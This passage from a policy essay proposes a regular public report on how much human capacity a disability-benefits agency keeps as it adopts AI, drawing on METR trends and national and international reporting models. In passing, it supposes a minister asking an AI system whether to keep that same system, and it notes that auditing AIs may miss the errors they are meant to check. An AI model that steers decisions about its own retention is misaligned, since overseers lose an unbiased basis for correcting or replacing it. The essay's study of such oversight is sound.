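| Four and a half months, the Treasury's reply to the 2025 report | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| Nine months, the Treasury's reply to the 2024 report | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Two years, the interval between the OBR's full projections | 6.7 | 100 times |

If a government took nine months to reply to a report, its agencies might no longer use the AI systems the report covered. The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so a nine-month wait would still cover between 2.3 and 2.8 doublings. The task lengths were much less certain and could be too high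 or too low by a factor of 2.3.

It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary office work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR tested tasks that depend on judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

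Deciding a disability claim involves both fixed rules and judgement about medical evidence, so the agency can't assume that AI will improve at METR's rate. It should use METR's trend to decide how often to check for changes, and test AI on the agency's own claims to find out what has changed. Checking too often does little harm if Naam is right, whereas checking too rarely could do a lot of harm if METR's trend carries over.

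A sensible schedule would be monthly data, a short update every quarter and a full report once a year, with an extra notice whenever the agency crosses a trigger. Monthly data have to come straight from the agency's case records, because surveys take too long. Monthly data also fluctuate by chance. If the agency plants 400 errors a month and staff catch 64 per cent, the true rate could easily be 5 percentage points higher or lower, so the specimen calls for action on that measure only after two bad months.

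### Where the fiscal model fails

The specimen has a small equivalent of the debt equation, in which next year's number of caseworkers equals this year's number minus those who leave plus those who qualify. No such equation connects unaided capacity to planted errors or complaints. The watchdog can keep a simple account of additions and losses for each measure, but it can't combine the measures into one total.

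A government that borrows too much eventually has to pay lenders a higher interest rate. An agency that loses its skilled staff saves money at first, because its wage bill falls immediately and the cost of replacing them comes later. One remedy is to record that cost as a liability in the agency's accounts, as governments already do with the cost of dismantling nuclear plants. In the 2030 baseline, the agency is 242 caseworkers short of its target. At £150,000 for each newly qualified caseworker, the liability would be about £36 million. However, officials would choose that price, and a minister could press them to lower it, which nobody can do with the interest rate set by the bond market.

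Companies hold much of the information a watchdog would need. For example, outsiders could not have done the study of Claude conversations in Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) without the company's records. Even an invited evaluator may not be able to publish what it finds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI is improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers have little chance of narrowing that range without the evidence Anthropic removed.

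A public agency has more power over its supplier than a watchdog has over the whole industry. It can refuse to buy a system unless the contract gives auditors access to test results, update records and logs of each decision. In the rest of the economy, confidential reporting might help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, points to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which addressed companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. It also suggests institutions that would collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews. Incident reports are good for finding new kinds of failure but poor for measuring a gradual trend, because nobody files one for a routine event such as a caseworker retiring.

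More worryingly, the people who receive the report may be losing the power to act on it, partly because of the corporate lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues expect. A minister might also rely on an AI system for advice about whether to keep that system, and have no officials left who could run the alternative. Governments can guard against this by passing rules such as the automatic actions in the specimen while they still have that power. A later parliament may reasonably object to being bound by an old rule, but repealing it would still be possible, unlike bringing back officials who have retired or forgotten the work.

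The watchdog's staff would probably rely on AI too, since nobody could read a million decisions a year. Their AI system might miss the same errors as the system it was examining. The watchdog should at least disclose how it uses AI, as ErnestScribbler does. He says that AI wrote practically all the code for his reanalysis, that he and the AI developed the ideas together, and that he wrote the text himself.

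People should also check a random sample of the AI's judgements, because disclosure doesn't show whether the results are right. They should draw the sample from all the records, including those the AI marked as irrelevant. If they recheck 400 judgements and disagree with 10 per cent, the rate across all the judgements is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. The watchdog could also calculate its headline measure without AI once a year, to make sure its staff still can.

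Finally, lost influence may be harder to recover than money. Governments can repay debt over decades, let inflation erode it, or default and start again. These can cause great hardship, but none destroys the country's ability to collect taxes. Human skills can disappear for good if no one is left to teach recruits.

If faster departures continued for five years in the specimen, only about 54 qualified caseworkers would be left. Suppose each could train two recruits at a time, with the same two-year course and failure rate as before. Even if departures slowed to the baseline rate, the number of caseworkers would double only about every two years. Returning to 600 would take roughly seven years, however much the government offered to pay. The report should therefore give the time needed to restore capacity as well as the cost. An agency could shorten that time by rehiring retired caseworkers,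 but only for the first few years.

### New Zealand's long-term insights briefings

New Zealand passed a law in 2020 to make its whole public service think further ahead. It required every department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. Officials chose the subjects and wrote the briefings independently of ministers, after consulting the public. The duty therefore covered many kinds of slow-building risk, not only public debt.

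Parliament has since narrowed the briefing requirement through an amendment that became law on 2 June 2026 (Public Service Commission, 2026). Individual departments no longer have to write briefings. Instead, the head of the prime minister's department must produce one for the whole public service in every three-year period, starting from 1 June 2026. That official must still work independently of ministers and consult the public on a draft.

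A single briefing could be better written and easier to notice than dozens of separate ones. But the *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* from the Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, warned that one central briefing would concentrate control and reduce the range of ideas. The group wanted departments to write joint briefings on each policy area instead, with the prime minister's department coordinating them. According to RNZ (2025), David Wilson, the Clerk of the House of Representatives, also raised concerns about the new process.

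A parliamentary committee received comments on the bill from 94 people and groups. Of these, 68 opposed it and 5 supported it (legislation.govt.nz, 2025). This opposition is weak evidence of support for the briefings, because most comments were about the removal of rules on diversity in public employment. Some submitters did ask how the public service would keep a long-term focus.

There is little public evidence that the briefings changed policy. Departments had completed only one round by October 2025, so there had been little time to judge them. In the Public Sector Journal (2025), Andrew Jackson wrote about why governments pay so little attention to foresight. The briefings could also be hard to find. In July 2026 the McGuinness Institute, a research organisation, emailed the Public Service Commission to say that the tax department's latest briefing was missing from the official list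 (*OIA 2026/14*, 2026). The institute assumed this was an administrative error.

The new timetable would be far too slow for a report on human influence. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. The 2026 law also doesn't require ministers to reply. A government that finds a reporting duty inconvenient can change it after a single round, so a new report needs early supporters outside government, such as claimants' groups and trade unions.

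### International reports on AI

The International AI Safety Report is closer in subject. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and 96 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), followed in February 2026. According to the report, 29 countries, the United Nations (UN), the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content.

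The 2026 edition covers part of the loss of human influence. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes the experts' concern that people trust AI's answers without checking them, and their finding that developers often keep important information to themselves. But the experts review existing research. They do not publish a fixed set of measures that readers could compare from year to year, as the specimen would.

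Its effect on policy is hard to establish. The organisers intended the second edition to inform a summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The summit gave governments an occasion to discuss the report, but they have no duty to reply to it, and there may have been no change in policy as a result. The newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* reports that the United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the government with the most influence over them has less obligation to consider the report's findings than the governments that backed it.

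The UN now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, includes human autonomy in one of its seven subject areas. The panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It plans to publish a report every year and shorter briefs on urgent or fast-moving issues. The next report is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. This is a better schedule than that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes has produced six main reports in 37 years.

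International panels can offer expertise that a small country lacks, and no single government can easily silence them. They are less suited to measuring what happens inside a benefits office. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that any central body assessing AI risk would face pressure from AI developers, which have commercial and political reasons to play down the dangers of their systems. A national watchdog would face that pressure too, but it could have legal access to the benefits agency's records.

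### Proposals for a wider report

Nobody appears to have proposed a regular public report on human influence with a legal duty to reply. The closest proposal comes from Moon and Boudreaux, who recommend tracking decisive coalitions. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. No official has to supply data for the website *Tracking AI Influence* or respond to it.

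Minimum levels of participation could easily become a formality if people approve whatever AI drafts. The planted errors in the specimen make this harder, but managers could train staff to recognise the planted cases, so the watchdog would have to design those cases itself and keep changing them.

A stronger objection is that the people who use public services may care more about good decisions than about who makes them. In the specimen, the share of wrong decisions has fallen from 9 to 6 per cent, or 600 fewer mistakes a week, many of which would have left a disabled person without money. If a report embarrassed ministers into slowing the use of AI, some of those mistakes would return. Readers can see this loss of accuracy if the report includes it, but the watchdog can't decide for them how much accuracy to give up to keep the ability to do without AI.

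It may also be too early for a regular report. Moon and Boudreaux acknowledge that there are no widely accepted measures of the erosion of human decision-making, and an official report could make weak measures look more reliable than they are. But if agencies wait for better measures, nobody can later test how well caseworkers decided claims before they began to use AI. An agency could start with the week-without-AI calculation, which needs only staff records, the number of claims and a day's trial in one office.
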